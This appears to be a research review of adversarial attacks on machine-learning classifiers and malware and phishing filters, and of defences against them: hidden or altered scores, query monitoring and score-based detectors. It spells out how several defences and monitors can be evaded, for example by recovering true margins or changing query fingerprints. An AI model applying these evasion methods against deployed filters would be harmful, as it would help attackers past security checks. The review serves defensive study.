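The 90 per cent figure is for Magika alone. The researchers also got malware past Gmail's entire detection system. They did this as a proof of concept, with Google's permission, and did not send the malware to other users. They then developed a more robust version of Magika, and a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded against it only 20 per cent of the time. Google has deployed this version in Gmail.

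### Which services return scores

Proofpoint and Cylance exposed scores meant to help their customers, but many other security systems give attackers no scores to guide their changes. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam detection as "invisible" in this sense. Several layers contribute to each decision, the result doesn't appear immediately, and the first layers are meant to block large-scale activity such as repeated queries. *Network intrusion detectors*, which look for attacks in network traffic, are also not designed to answer outsiders' queries, according to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026).

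Public image-recognition services return more detail because their customers pay for the results. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues say in *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) that such services often return scores for the top few classes, and cite the 2024 versions of object-detection services from api4ai and Clarifai. They add that many other AI services return only a label. Google Cloud Vision returned up to ten scored labels when Ilyas and colleagues attacked it.

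Even a list of two classes includes the runner-up, which is enough for an untargeted attack.

### Pictures outside the laboratory

A picture that fools a classifier may no longer fool it after a website compresses the picture. It may also trigger an automatic detector or look odd to a moderator. Panebianco and colleagues tested four score-based attacks for all three problems. They used their own copy of a ResNet152V2 network instead of an online service, and altered photographs of cats until the network classified them as dogs.

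The four attacks were Square Attack, the single-value and wave versions of SimBA, and ECLIPSE, the researchers' own method. ECLIPSE estimates part of the gradient from the returned scores, then blurs the estimate so neighbouring pixels change together. It also uses a second network, on the attacker's computer, to choose which parts of the picture to work on.

For the compression and automatic detection tests, the researchers made 150 altered pictures with each attack. They measured detection by AUROC, where 0.50 is no better than guessing. Separately, 127 people rated how visible the changes were.

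| Attack | Lost less than 0.05 of the "dog" score in JPEG compression | Lost less than 0.3 | Detector's AUROC | Ratings of "not altered" or "slightly visible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 18.7% | 89.3% | 0.50 | 62.6% |
| Square Attack | 15.3% | 26.7% | 0.96 | 8.9% |
| SimBA, single values | 2.0% | 4.0% | 0.63 | 27.2% |
| SimBA, waves | 1.3% | 4.7% | 0.73 | 82.3% |

Panebianco and colleagues describe ECLIPSE's 89 per cent as success after compression, which overstates the result. The attack stops once the score for "dog" passes 0.5. If compression then lowers that score by 0.29, it could be little more than 0.2, and "cat" might well be ahead again. By their stricter measure, fewer than one in five of the pictures survived compression.

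JPEG compression discards fine detail, which probably explains why the two attacks that make coarser changes did best. Removing the blurring from ECLIPSE cut the share of surviving pictures from 18.7 to 0.7 per cent and raised the median number of queries from 8,125 to 12,870.

No attack did well on every measure, and ECLIPSE's balance across them is less impressive than it looks in the table. The attacks in the first three columns could change each colour value by up to 0.1, or about 26 brightness steps, but the people surveyed saw pictures made with half that limit. Their ratings therefore don't show how visible the changes were in the pictures used for the compression test. An attacker who expected compression could also allow for it during the search, and might do better than these results.

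### What attackers do in practice

NIST's examples of evasion by people with something to gain are far simpler and required none of the small, calculated changes of a typical adversarial example. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, which several US states used for unemployment benefits. People wore masks or presented deepfakes or pictures of someone else. In a later case, US prosecutors said that a man had used wigs to get fake driving licences verified as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

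Apruzzese and colleagues looked for such calculated changes in data from a security company. The company's detector of *phishing* pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords, sent uncertain cases to human experts. The researchers counted about 9,000 of these cases in July 2022, though NIST gives 4,600. Most were unlike anything in the training data. Among the rest, they examined 100 that seemed designed to evade the detector.

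*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) reproduces earlier counts of the tricks used on phishing pages. Twenty-five pages showed the company's name in a different style, 20 used cropping, 16 left out the name and 11 stretched the logo. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) found that a similar change, removing the logo, was enough to defeat detectors that identify a page's brand by its logo.

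The 100 pages are limited evidence because the researchers inferred the attackers' intentions from the pages themselves, and some of the oddities may have been accidents. The detector had also marked these pages as uncertain, so they went to human review instead of passing as harmless. The sample therefore excluded pages that scored as clearly harmless, which are the pages a successful score-based attack would produce.

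Apruzzese and colleagues also searched a public collection of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples. They say they cannot prove that real attackers never compute gradients. An attacker who worked on a copy of a filter, as in the Proofpoint case, would send the real filter only the finished messages, and the victim might never learn how the attacker made them. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated in May 2026 that there was no concrete evidence of attackers using gradients in a real network intrusion, but it relied on Apruzzese's earlier work, so it adds little independent support.

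*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published cases of real-world attacks and found that academics had carried out some of them without malice, even when the target was a system in use. Others would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted.

The most plausible reason for the preference is that calculated attacks take more effort. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Nasr and colleagues agree that calculated attacks are rarely the easiest option, but consider Gmail an exception. Hiding malicious behaviour from a specialised scanner is usually laborious, whereas anyone with the published Magika model could use existing methods to get a malicious file sent to the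 wrong scanner.

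## Does hiding or altering the scores stop the attacks?

A service can round its network's scores, withhold them, add noise to them or replace them with misleading ones. These defences leave the network and its boundaries between classes unchanged, so it still mislabels the same altered photographs. They can only make those photographs harder to find. Most do, but often by much less when the attacker knows which defence the service uses.

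### Rounding and truncation

Rounded to two decimal places, the scores for the cat photograph are cat 0.99, dog 0.01, fox 0.00 and guacamole 0.00. An attacker aiming for "guacamole" sees 0.00 until the guacamole logit has risen from −2 to about 4.7, more than half the increase needed. If each successful change adds 0.05 to that logit, the attacker can't distinguish the first 134 successes from failures.

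Rounding hides less from an attacker who will accept any wrong label. If only dog's logit rises, cat's rounded probability drops to 0.98 after a rise of about 0.75, out of the 5 units needed. Rounding also hides much less near the end of the search than at the start, because the probabilities become more sensitive as the gap closes. Once cat leads dog by only 1 unit, raising dog's logit by 0.05 lowers cat's probability by about 0.01, enough to show up at two decimals.

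An attacker can get the attack started by trying larger changes, as Square Attack already does, or by starting from a photograph of the target class, such as guacamole. Ilyas and colleagues started from such a photograph when a service returned only its top label and score, and their attack took about four times as many queries as one with the full list of scores.

Honest users lose little. Rounding to two decimals changes no probability by more than 0.005, although users can no longer tell a class at 0.004 from one at 0.000006. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) remark in passing that a defender can easily stop score-based attacks by truncating the scores or adding noise. The noise experiments described below are less encouraging.

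### Returning only the label

When a service returns only the label "cat", the attacker can use the distance from the photograph to the point where the label changes as a score instead. Suppose the attacker blends the cat photograph with one of guacamole. Somewhere between the two, the label switches. By testing the halfway point and then repeatedly halving the remaining interval, the attacker can locate the switch to within a thousandth of the distance between the photographs in ten queries. The attacker then looks for directions in which the switch is closer to the cat photograph.

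One method, RayS, searches only directions in which every colour value changes by the same amount, some up and some down. If a pattern of ups and downs changes the label from "cat" to "guacamole" at 40 brightness steps, the attacker reverses the pattern in one part of the picture and measures again how many steps are needed. If the number falls to 36, the attacker keeps the reversal. The attacker reverses smaller parts as the search goes on.

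RayS starts from a fixed pattern, which may not reach the chosen class at any distance. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) instead take the starting pattern from a picture of the target class. For each colour value, they record only whether the guacamole picture is brighter or darker than the cat picture. They then move every value by the typical difference between the two pictures and check the label with a single query. If the label isn't "guacamole", they rotate, crop, recolour or add noise to the guacamole picture and try again. Once a pattern works, they refine it with RayS's search.

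The table shows how often this produced a randomly chosen wrong label within the perturbation budget.

| Pictures | Budget, in brightness steps | 500 queries | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | Best earlier attack at 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 14.4% | 31.3% | 69.5% | 81.0% | 69.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 2.3% | 5.3% | 21.6% | 30.4% | 26.1% |
| ImageNet | 51 | 17.1% | 24.6% | 35.6% | 40.2% | 35.5% |

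The ImageNet budget allows a change of 51 steps out of 255, which is a fifth of the full brightness range and four times what Ilyas and colleagues allowed when their label-only attack took a median of 2.7 million queries. The drop from millions of queries to thousands therefore comes from an easier task as well as better methods.

However, the attacker in these tests had only one picture of the target class. With 30 pictures, the success rate on ImageNet at 5,000 queries rose from 40.2 to 77.4 per cent. Against a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples, the attack with one picture succeeded only 5.7 per cent of the time, but that was still more than four times the rate of the best rival attack.

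Returning only labels therefore makes attacks harder, particularly when the attacker wants to force a specific label with a small change to the input. It also harms honest users more than the other options do, because they can no longer tell when the classifier is unsure. A clinic, for example, could no longer use the scores to decide which scans are uncertain enough to send to a specialist.

### Random noise

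A service can keep returning scores but make them unreliable. *Random Noise Defense* (2021) adds slight random noise to each picture before the network processes it, while *Boundary Defense* (2022) adds noise to the logits.

Suppose the service adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every logit. The attacker makes a change that closes the gap between cat and guacamole by 0.05 and compares the gap before and after. Each comparison involves four noisy logits, so its noise has a standard deviation of 2, or 40 times the real effect. The attacker will judge the change correctly only about 51 per cent of the time.

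The attacker can reduce the noise by sending the same picture repeatedly and averaging the replies, which divides the noise by the square root of the number of replies. Reducing it to the size of the effect takes 1,600 replies for each version of the picture. If a change closes the gap by 0.5 instead, 16 replies are enough. Noise therefore works best against attacks that advance in tiny steps.

*Random Logit Scaling* tested whether Square Attack could overcome noise in the picture or the logits by averaging replies from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. With up to 1,000 queries, one per step, the attack succeeded on 57 per cent of pictures against either kind of noise. When it averaged ten replies per step, using up to 10,000 queries, it succeeded on 83 per cent against the weaker of two levels of picture noise and 70 per cent against logit noise.

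Much of that gain came from the extra queries. In a separate run, Square Attack without averaging reached 90 and 66 per cent with the same limit of 10,000 queries. Averaging 25 replies gave 97 and 87 per cent, which suggests that heavier averaging does help. However, those runs used a different set of pictures, and the amount of averaging doesn't explain how the average number of queries per success changed.

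Noise also causes some wrong answers for honest users. Logit noise of this size reverses the order of cat and dog in about 2 of 10,000 queries when cat's logit is 5 higher, and in about a quarter of queries when it is 1 higher. On ImageNet, logit noise lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, and the stronger picture noise lowered it by 2.1 points.

### Scores that point the wrong way

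*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proposed a defence, AAA, that changes the scores systematically instead of at random. An attacker keeps a change if it reduces the margin. AAA reports a false margin that grows as the true one shrinks, so changes that help the attack appear to hurt it.

AAA divides the possible margins into intervals of width τ (tau), usually 6 logit units, and reverses the order within each interval. If L is the true margin and c is the centre of its interval, the simplest version, AAA-linear, reports

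reported margin = c − (L − c)

The cat photograph's margin of 5 lies between 0 and 6, so c is 3 and the service reports a margin of 1. If the attacker reduces the true margin to 4, the reported margin rises to 2, and the attacker discards the change. The service's alteration never changes the label, because the reported margin stays positive as long as the true one does.

AAA also adjusts the logits to keep the top probability close to a calibrated value. On a CIFAR-10 network, this reduced the expected calibration error from 3.5 to 2.5 per cent. Individual scores can still be far off. For example, if the reported margin is 1, the probability for cat can be at most 0.73, although the network's original output was 0.99.

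AAA worked very well against attackers who didn't know about it. After 2,500 queries of Square Attack with a budget of 8 brightness steps, the undefended network classified 0.09 per cent of the pictures correctly. With AAA-linear, it classified 80.6 per cent correctly. Adding random noise to the pictures instead gave 49.2 per cent, and a network trained on adversarial examples reached 67.4 per cent.

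An attacker who knows about AAA-linear can simply keep the changes that raise the reported margin. Chen, Huang and colleagues tried this themselves, and accuracy after 100 queries fell from 81.4 to 57.3 per cent. They therefore designed AAA-sine, which reports a wavy version of the true margin:

reported margin = L − 0.7τ · sin(2π(L − c)/τ)

| True margin | Reported by AAA-linear | Reported by AAA-sine |
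|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.6 |

The table leaves out the calibration adjustment. An attacker who always lowers the reported margin gets stuck at a true margin of about 4.3, where the reported margin reaches its minimum of 0.2, while one who always raises it moves away from the class boundary. In the 2022 tests, accuracy stayed above 76 per cent whether the attacker searched in the usual direction, the opposite direction or both.

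Those tests didn't include an attacker who changes direction after getting stuck. Starting from a margin of 5, such an attacker lowers the reported margin until the true margin is 4.3, raises it until the true margin is 1.7, and then lowers it again until the label changes.

Two papers from 2026 showed that switching direction works. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) attacked a RegNet-Y network on ImageNet with up to 2,500 queries. Switching direction cut the network's accuracy from 61.7 to 41.5 per cent with AAA-sine, and from 79.9 to 17.5 per cent with AAA-linear. *Random Logit Scaling* calls the same idea the Pendulum attack, which switches after a fixed number of failures in a row. Switching after ten raised Square Attack's success rate against AAA-sine on CIFAR-10 from 45.8 to 81.4 per cent.

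AAA-sine still made the attack more expensive. It raised the average number of queries per successful attack from 115 to 2,946, or from about 17 cents to $4.42 at the 2019 price of Google's vision service.

### Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues argue that any smooth curve has stretches where the attacker can make progress by going in one direction. Their own defence therefore makes the reported margin jump. It also uses intervals of width τ = 6, but within each one it switches repeatedly between two lines. If b is the bottom of the interval and h is 0.3, the lines are

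upper line: b + hτ + (1 − h)(L − b)

lower line: b + hτ − h(L − b)

The service switches between two lines every 0.12 logit units. As the attacker makes progress, the reported margin falls on the upper line and rises on the lower one.

For the cat photograph, the true margin of 5 falls on the lower line, so the service reports 0.30. A margin of 4.9 falls on the upper line and gives 5.23, while a margin of 4.8 falls on the lower line again and gives 0.36. An attacker looking for a value below 0.30 would reject both improvements, along with every smaller margin that left the label as "cat". An attacker looking for higher values instead gets stuck on the upper line in the same way.

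The defence keeps every label but can distort the scores badly. Fu and colleagues implement it by changing only the top class's score. For the cat photograph, this lowers the probability of cat from 0.99 to 0.54. A nearly identical photograph with a margin of 4.9 would get 0.99. The margin never changes by more than τ, but 6 logit units are enough to make a near-certain prediction look barely more likely than not.

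Fu and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a version that chooses between the lines at random. If p is the chance of choosing the upper line and no single change can move the margin by more than ε, an ordinary attack with unlimited queries succeeds with a probability of at most

p^⌊(τ − ε)/ε⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With p = 0.5 and ε = 1, this is about 3 per cent. With ε = 3 it is 50 per cent, so the guarantee is weak against attacks that make large changes. It also assumes a starting margin of at least τ, which the cat photograph doesn't have. In the experiments, ordinary Square Attack succeeded on about 24 per cent of pictures for RegNet-Y, far more often than the bound would allow if each change had only a small effect.

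The table shows the accuracy of that network on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that it classified correctly before the attack. The "exploring" attack sometimes accepts a change that makes the reported margin worse. Simulated annealing does the same, but less and less often as the search goes on.

| Attack | No defence | Picture noise | AAA-sine | AAA-linear | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
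| Ordinary Square Attack | 3.1% | 53.8% | 61.7% | 79.9% | 76.4% |
| Exploring | 32.4% | 56.3% | 62.1% | 76.7% | 69.4% |
| Simulated annealing | 61.5% | 58.4% | 62.6% | 68.5% | 66.3% |
| Switching direction | 6.9% | 58.2% | 41.5% | 17.5% | 77.7% |

Fu and colleagues treat 66.3 per cent accuracy as their defence's worst case under adaptive attack. But simulated annealing is a poor attack on any network, leaving even the undefended one with 61.5 per cent accuracy. Its failure here is little evidence of how well the defence would work against an attack designed to defeat it.

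An attacker who knows τ and h can use the formula to recover the true margin from every reply and then run an ordinary attack, so the defence's strength depends on keeping τ and h secret. The lower line never goes above b + hτ and the upper line never goes below it, so the attacker can tell from the reported margin which line the service used. For the cat photograph, b + hτ is 1.8. A report of 0.30 must come from the lower line, which gives a true margin of (1.8 − 0.30)/0.3 = 5. A report of 5.23 must come from the upper line, which gives (5.23 − 1.8)/0.7 = 4.9. None of the four attacks in the table recovers the margin this way.

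### Random Logit Scaling

*Random Logit Scaling* proposes multiplying all the logits by a random positive number, with a new draw for every query:

z′ = m · z, where m is drawn evenly from the range a to b

Multiplying the logits by a random number m is temperature scaling with a random temperature, so it preserves the order of the classes. Cat's probability is 0.897 when m is 0.5 and 0.99995 when m is 2, so an attacker who sees the probability rise can't tell whether the picture or the multiplier caused it.

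The main tests used multiplier ranges of 0.5 to 10 and 0.5 to 1,000. With the wider range, about 99 per cent of multipliers are above 10, which puts cat at least 50 logit units ahead of dog, so nearly every reply is "cat, 1.0000". Using the wider range is therefore close to returning only the label.

With a limit of 10,000 queries, the narrower range reduced Square Attack's success rate on an ImageNet ResNet-50 from 100 to 59.6 per cent, and the wider one to 48.5 per cent. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the success rates were 59.9 and 43.1 per cent. The defence raised that network's expected calibration error from 2.7 to 4.0 per cent with the narrower range and to 4.5 per cent with the wider one.

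The paper offers no certified guarantee and acknowledges that enough repeated queries can cancel out the randomness. In its tests, averaging ten replies raised Square Attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 40 to 55 per cent for the narrower range, and from 36 to 43 per cent for the wider one. With 50 or 100 replies, the rate was between 70 and 74 per cent for both ranges, although those runs used different pictures.

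An attacker may not need to average. Multiplying all the logits by m multiplies every gap between them by m, so the ratio of two gaps stays the same. For the cat photograph, the gap between cat and dog divided by the gap between cat and fox is 5/7 for every multiplier. This ratio reaches zero exactly when the dog logit equals the cat logit, so an attacker could track it instead of the margin. The averaging attack in the paper does not use this ratio.

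The paper assumes that the service returns the scaled logits, which would make the ratio easy to calculate. If the service returned only probabilities, those for dog and fox would often round to zero when the multiplier was large, and the attacker would have to repeat the query until the multiplier was small.

### Gradient Confusion Defense

Javeri and colleagues proposed a defence that uses the network's own gradients to choose misleading scores. Their *Gradient Confusion Defense* looks for probabilities whose margin appears to shrink in directions that differ as much as possible from the true ones. If f is the true gap between the top two probabilities and f̃ is the gap in the reply, the defence tries to

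minimise ⟨∇f, ∇f̃⟩, with the total change in the probabilities limited to 0.5

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is negative when the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions. An exact solution is impractical, so the service approximates it:

1. It calculates how each logit responds to each colour value in the picture.
2. It uses these responses to work out which misleading gradient would be best.
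3. It searches for probabilities that match this gradient as closely as the limit allows, adjusting only 20 classes for ImageNet.
4. It rescales the probabilities to sum to one and, if the top label has changed, restores it.

This defence adds about 15 per cent to the running time and, unlike the others here, needs access to the network's gradients. It always gives the same reply for the same picture, so attackers have no randomness to average out.

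Javeri and colleagues compared it with AAA-sine and Random Logit Scaling at its narrower range. Each attack in the second column could make up to 1,000 queries. For the third column, they ran Square Attack once with ten-reply averaging and once with Pendulum switching, and used the better result.

| Defence | Square Attack's success, CIFAR-10 | Better of two adaptive attacks, ImageNet | Average total change in the probabilities, ImageNet |
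|---|---|---|---|
| AAA-sine | 43.4% | 40.5% | 0.28 |
| Random Logit Scaling | 47.3% | 36.2% | 0.33 |
| Gradient Confusion Defense | 30.7% | 30.1% | 0.58 |

Attacks succeed least often against the new defence, which also distorts the scores most. Its average total change of 0.58 is equivalent to moving 29 percentage points from one class to others, for example if cat fell from 0.99 to 0.70. This average exceeds the limit of 0.5, presumably because the service rescales and corrects the probabilities after applying the limit.

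The adaptive tests are weak evidence for the new defence because neither method was designed to defeat it. Averaging can't help against a defence without randomness, and the Pendulum attack was designed for AAA-sine's waves. The new defence also didn't beat AAA-sine in every test. On the ImageNet Vision Transformer in the third column, ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 33.8 per cent of pictures against the new defence and 26.7 per cent against AAA-sine.

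Javeri and colleagues say they prove that the defence slows attacks that estimate gradients. Their theorem gives an upper bound on how far such an attack can be from finishing after a given number of steps, and the defence raises that bound. A higher upper bound allows slower progress but doesn't prove it. Fu and colleagues make the same objection to the theory behind *Random Noise Defense*, which they say needed a lower bound.

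A separate theorem gives a lower bound on how often random search misjudges a change. Before a correction for step size, the bound is the angle between the true and apparent gradients divided by 180 degrees. Over 100 steps of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 pictures, the average angle was around 25 to 28 degrees, which gives an uncorrected bound of about one mistake in seven steps. The correction grows with the step size and the number of colour values, and can make the bound uninformative.

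At an angle of 28 degrees, a small step in the apparent direction still makes 88 per cent as much progress as an equal step in the true one. A 12 per cent loss seems too small to explain a fall in success from 99 to 31 per cent, so the defence may also work in some way that the angles don't measure.

### What altered scores leave exposed

AAA and its three successors keep the predicted label, which is their main advantage for honest users. For the same reason, they have no effect on label-only attacks such as GuidedRay, which would send the same queries and get the same labels without them. They also do nothing against white-box or transfer attacks.

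Even against score-based attacks, defenses that hide or alter the scores can't prevent an early lucky guess. Square Attack starts by adding stripes to the image, which sometimes change the label before the attacker has used any scores. Its successes took an average of only 14 queries on ImageNet against the wider range of Random Logit Scaling, and 11 on CIFAR-10 against Gradient Confusion Defense. Most of the images on which it still succeeded were evidently so close to a decision boundary that it needed almost no search.

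These defences therefore make some pictures harder to attack but barely protect others. They help most when the attacker doesn't know about them. A service might keep its defence secret for a while, but the formulas and usual settings are public, and an attacker whose search keeps stalling has reason to suspect a defence.

### Watching for suspicious queries

A service can also check its queries for signs of an attack, since an attacker typically sends many versions of one picture. An early system compared each query with others from the same account, which an attacker could evade by using several accounts. *Blacklight* compares queries from all users. It rounds each colour value coarsely, cuts the picture into short strips and calculates a fingerprint for each strip. If a new query shares too many fingerprints with an earlier one, Blacklight flags it. This can also detect label-only attacks,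 which altering the scores doesn't prevent.

Honest users also send similar pictures. A security camera, for instance, may submit thousands of nearly identical frames. Lee and colleagues mixed attack queries with ordinary photographs and camera stills, and averaged the results over five attacks on ImageNet.

| Detector | Attack queries flagged | Honest queries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 91% | 42% |
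| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 54% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues' detector | 100% | 6% |

(They define these rates inconsistently, so the figures are more useful for comparing the detectors than for predicting how many customers a service would wrongly flag.)

Lee and colleagues' detector first looks for similar queries, as Blacklight does, and then tracks the probability of the class predicted for the first query in the group. During an attack this probability tends to drift, because each query builds on earlier ones. For camera stills, they expect it to vary without a trend. Tracking the probability lets the detector use a looser similarity test without flagging every camera. A camera filming a slow sunset might still produce a drift.

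Attackers have found several ways around similarity checks. Lee and colleagues evaded Blacklight by changing one colour value in each strip by one coarse level, which alters the fingerprints but barely affects the picture. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) added randomness to a label-only attack, and Blacklight detected none of the modified attack's runs on ImageNet. Another method, OARS, probes the detector to find how much random variation each query needs.

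Lee and colleagues report that their detector withstands OARS because the variation needed to escape detection ruins the attack. But OARS was built to defeat similarity checks. An attacker who knew about the drift check could try to hide the drift too, for example by mixing in similar pictures whose scores move the other way.

The detector may also act too late, because it checks for drift only after at least 15 similar queries. On average, it identified attacks within 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. Square Attack's median on an undefended ResNet-50 was 11 queries, so at least half of those attacks would be over before the check began, though the service could still close the account afterwards. Monitoring is more useful against long attacks, so a service has reason to combine it with hidden or altered scores, which can force an attacker to make thousands of queries instead of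 11.

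## Do the small probabilities reveal that an input has been manipulated?

Query monitoring can spot an attack only after many queries. A service would be better protected if it could recognise a manipulated picture from that picture alone, and the scores its network already computes might reveal the manipulation. An attack designed only to produce a wrong top label does nothing to keep the other scores realistic. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers built several detectors on this idea. The detectors caught most attacks that were not designed to evade them. Where other researchers tested them against attacks that were, they caught very few.

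### Traces of an attack

Suppose an attacker raises guacamole's logit in the cat photograph until it just passes cat's, and leaves the other logits alone. The prediction is now "guacamole", but cat is a very close runner-up, which would be odd for a real bowl of guacamole. If the attacker keeps pushing, cat's probability shrinks to almost nothing, but guacamole's logit climbs far above its usual level. The table compares both results with two honest pictures. (The logits for the real guacamole are made up.)

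| Picture | Logits (cat, dog, fox, guacamole) | Top probability | Distance from uniform | Entropy of the residual probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat photograph | 10, 5, 3, −2 | 0.99 | 1.34 | 0.37 |
| Real guacamole | −1, 1, 0, 11 | 1.00 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Attack that stops early | 10, 5, 3, 10.1 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Attack that keeps going | 10, 5, 3, 60 | 1.00 | 1.39 | 0.05 |

The distance from uniform is zero when all four classes are equally likely and 1.39 when one class has all the probability. The last column is zero when one class has all the residual probability and 1.10 when three classes share it equally. Both attacks stand out on at least one measure. Real attacks produce less clear patterns because changing the pixels changes every logit at once. An unaltered but blurry picture can also produce two nearly equal probabilities.

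### Distance from an even split

The distance in the table comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the softmax output and an even split over n classes:

distance = p₁ ln(n·p₁) + p₂ ln(n·p₂) + … + pₙ ln(n·pₙ)

Attacks that stop when the wrong class reaches about 50 per cent are often easy to detect this way, because the classifier is usually more confident on unmodified inputs. An attack that continues until the classifier is equally confident in the wrong class would go undetected. Hendrycks and Gimpel don't report how many attacks the measure catches.

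They also tested how hard it is for an attacker to fake a typical distance. They attacked CIFAR-10 pictures and required each manipulated picture's distance to stay close to the average for unmanipulated pictures, with closeness measured in standard deviations.

| Allowed deviation from the honest average | Attacks that succeeded | Euclidean size of the change | Largest change to any colour value, in brightness steps |
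|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 100% | 0.43 | 21 |
| 1 standard deviation | 83% | 1.38 | 26 |
| 1/2 standard deviation | 63% | 1.08 | 26 |
| 1/4 standard deviation | 70% | 2.82 | 39 |

Faking the distance made the changes 2.5 to 6.6 times as large, and some attacks failed. The figures don't rise steadily as the rule gets stricter, so they only roughly indicate how much larger the changes must be. Hendrycks and Gimpel acknowledged that attackers could already bypass this detector, but hoped that combining several detectors would force attackers to make changes that are easy to notice.

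### Entropy among the wrong classes

Pang, Du and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, looked only at how the residual probabilities are divided. They divide each residual probability by the total of all the residual probabilities, so that the results sum to one, and then calculate the entropy of those shares:

non-maximal entropy = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + …), where qᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − top probability)

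For the cat photograph, the shares of the non-cat probability are 0.880 for dog, 0.119 for fox and 0.0008 for guacamole. Their entropy is 0.37, and the maximum for three classes is ln 3, or about 1.10. The entropy doesn't depend on the cat logit, so it measures something other than confidence.

In an ordinary network, honest pictures don't have a standard value. A cat that looks like a dog has a low entropy, and a cat that looks like nothing else on the list has a higher one. A threshold strict enough to catch attacks would therefore also reject many honest pictures. Pang and colleagues' solution was to train the network so that every honest picture has nearly the maximum entropy. They call the method *reverse cross-entropy*:

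1. Give each training picture a reversed label, with zero for the true class and equal shares for the rest. A cat's label becomes (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3).
2. Train the network on these labels with ordinary cross-entropy, so that it learns to give the true class the lowest score and all the others the same score.
3. After training, reverse the sign of every logit before applying softmax.

For example, the trained network might give the cat photograph logits of −6, 3.9, 4 and 4.1. Reversing the signs gives 6, −3.9, −4 and −4.1. The cat class then has a probability of 0.9999, and the entropy of the other three classes is 1.095, almost the maximum.

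Softening the ordinary labels would also even out the probabilities of the wrong classes, but it would train the network to give the true class a probability below 1. With reverse cross-entropy, the true class's final probability still approaches 1 as training improves. Pang and colleagues also prove that if the network's output is within α of the reversed label, the final probabilities of any two wrong classes differ by at most a multiple of α². With ordinary training or softened labels, the bound shrinks only in proportion to α.

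Reverse cross-entropy trains the network to even out the probabilities of the wrong classes. The residual probabilities can then help reveal manipulation, but they no longer show which classes a picture resembles.

### Why equal residual probabilities might help

The argument for the method is geometric. The values in the network's last hidden layer place each picture at a point in a space, which is divided into one region per class. Within the cat region, the points where dog, fox and guacamole have exactly equal probabilities form a thin set. With three classes in a plane, for example, this set is a line. Reverse cross-entropy pulls unmanipulated cat pictures towards the set. If a detector then rejects inputs with low entropy, an attacker's picture must fall in a narrow strip around the set to pass.

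If the three wrong classes must stay tied, cat can lose its lead only when all four classes are equal, at 0.25 each. A service can easily reject such an uncertain prediction. In the ordinary network, an attacker who kept the differences between dog, fox and guacamole fixed would reach a tie between cat and dog at 0.47 each, which looks less suspicious.

However, these distances are between features inside the network, and a small change to the pixels can move the features a long way. An attacker could also move the features past the four-way tie into the strip where the network places unmanipulated pictures of guacamole.

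### Results for reverse cross-entropy

The training method barely changed accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the error rate fell from 7.13 to 7.02 per cent for a ResNet-32 and rose from 6.49 to 6.60 per cent for a ResNet-56.

Pang and colleagues relied mainly on *kernel density* for detection, which measures how close a picture's features are to those of training pictures with the same predicted label. They describe it as combining the information in confidence and non-maximal entropy. The table gives the AUROC for both measures on CIFAR-10. An AUROC of 50 per cent is no better than guessing. None of the attacks took the detector into account.

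| Attack | Entropy, ordinary training | Entropy, reverse training | Density, ordinary training | Density, reverse training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 66.9% | 91.4% | 99.7% | 98.0% |
| Iterative gradient sign | 64.6% | 70.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Iterative, aimed at the least likely class | 37.1% | 77.8% | 84.2% | 93.9% |
| Carlini and Wagner's, smallest change | 50.2% | 94.7% | 95.3% | 98.2% |
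| Carlini and Wagner's, high confidence | 28.8% | 53.6% | 75.4% | 91.8% |

Reverse training improved the entropy measure against every attack, but entropy alone was still close to chance against the high-confidence attack. In ordinary networks, two of the attacks produced pictures whose residual probabilities were more evenly spread than those of unaltered pictures, while the detector flags pictures with a less even spread. Most of the final protection therefore came from the density measure.

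Pang and colleagues also tested an attack designed to fool both the classifier and the density detector. They counted the detector as evaded if the altered picture had a density above the median for training pictures. With ordinary training, every attack on CIFAR-10 evaded the detector, with a typical change of 1.3 brightness steps per colour value. With reverse training, 88 per cent did, with a typical change of 3.9 steps. A detector used in practice would need a threshold well below the median to avoid rejecting half of all unaltered pictures, so it could miss even more of these attacks.

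The detector did better on MNIST, where only 23 per cent evaded it and the typical change rose from 17 to 32 steps. Pang and colleagues argue that people can see the added noise in such pictures. Their argument is more convincing for MNIST than for CIFAR-10, where the typical change of 3.9 steps is less than half of what the common budget of 8 steps permits.

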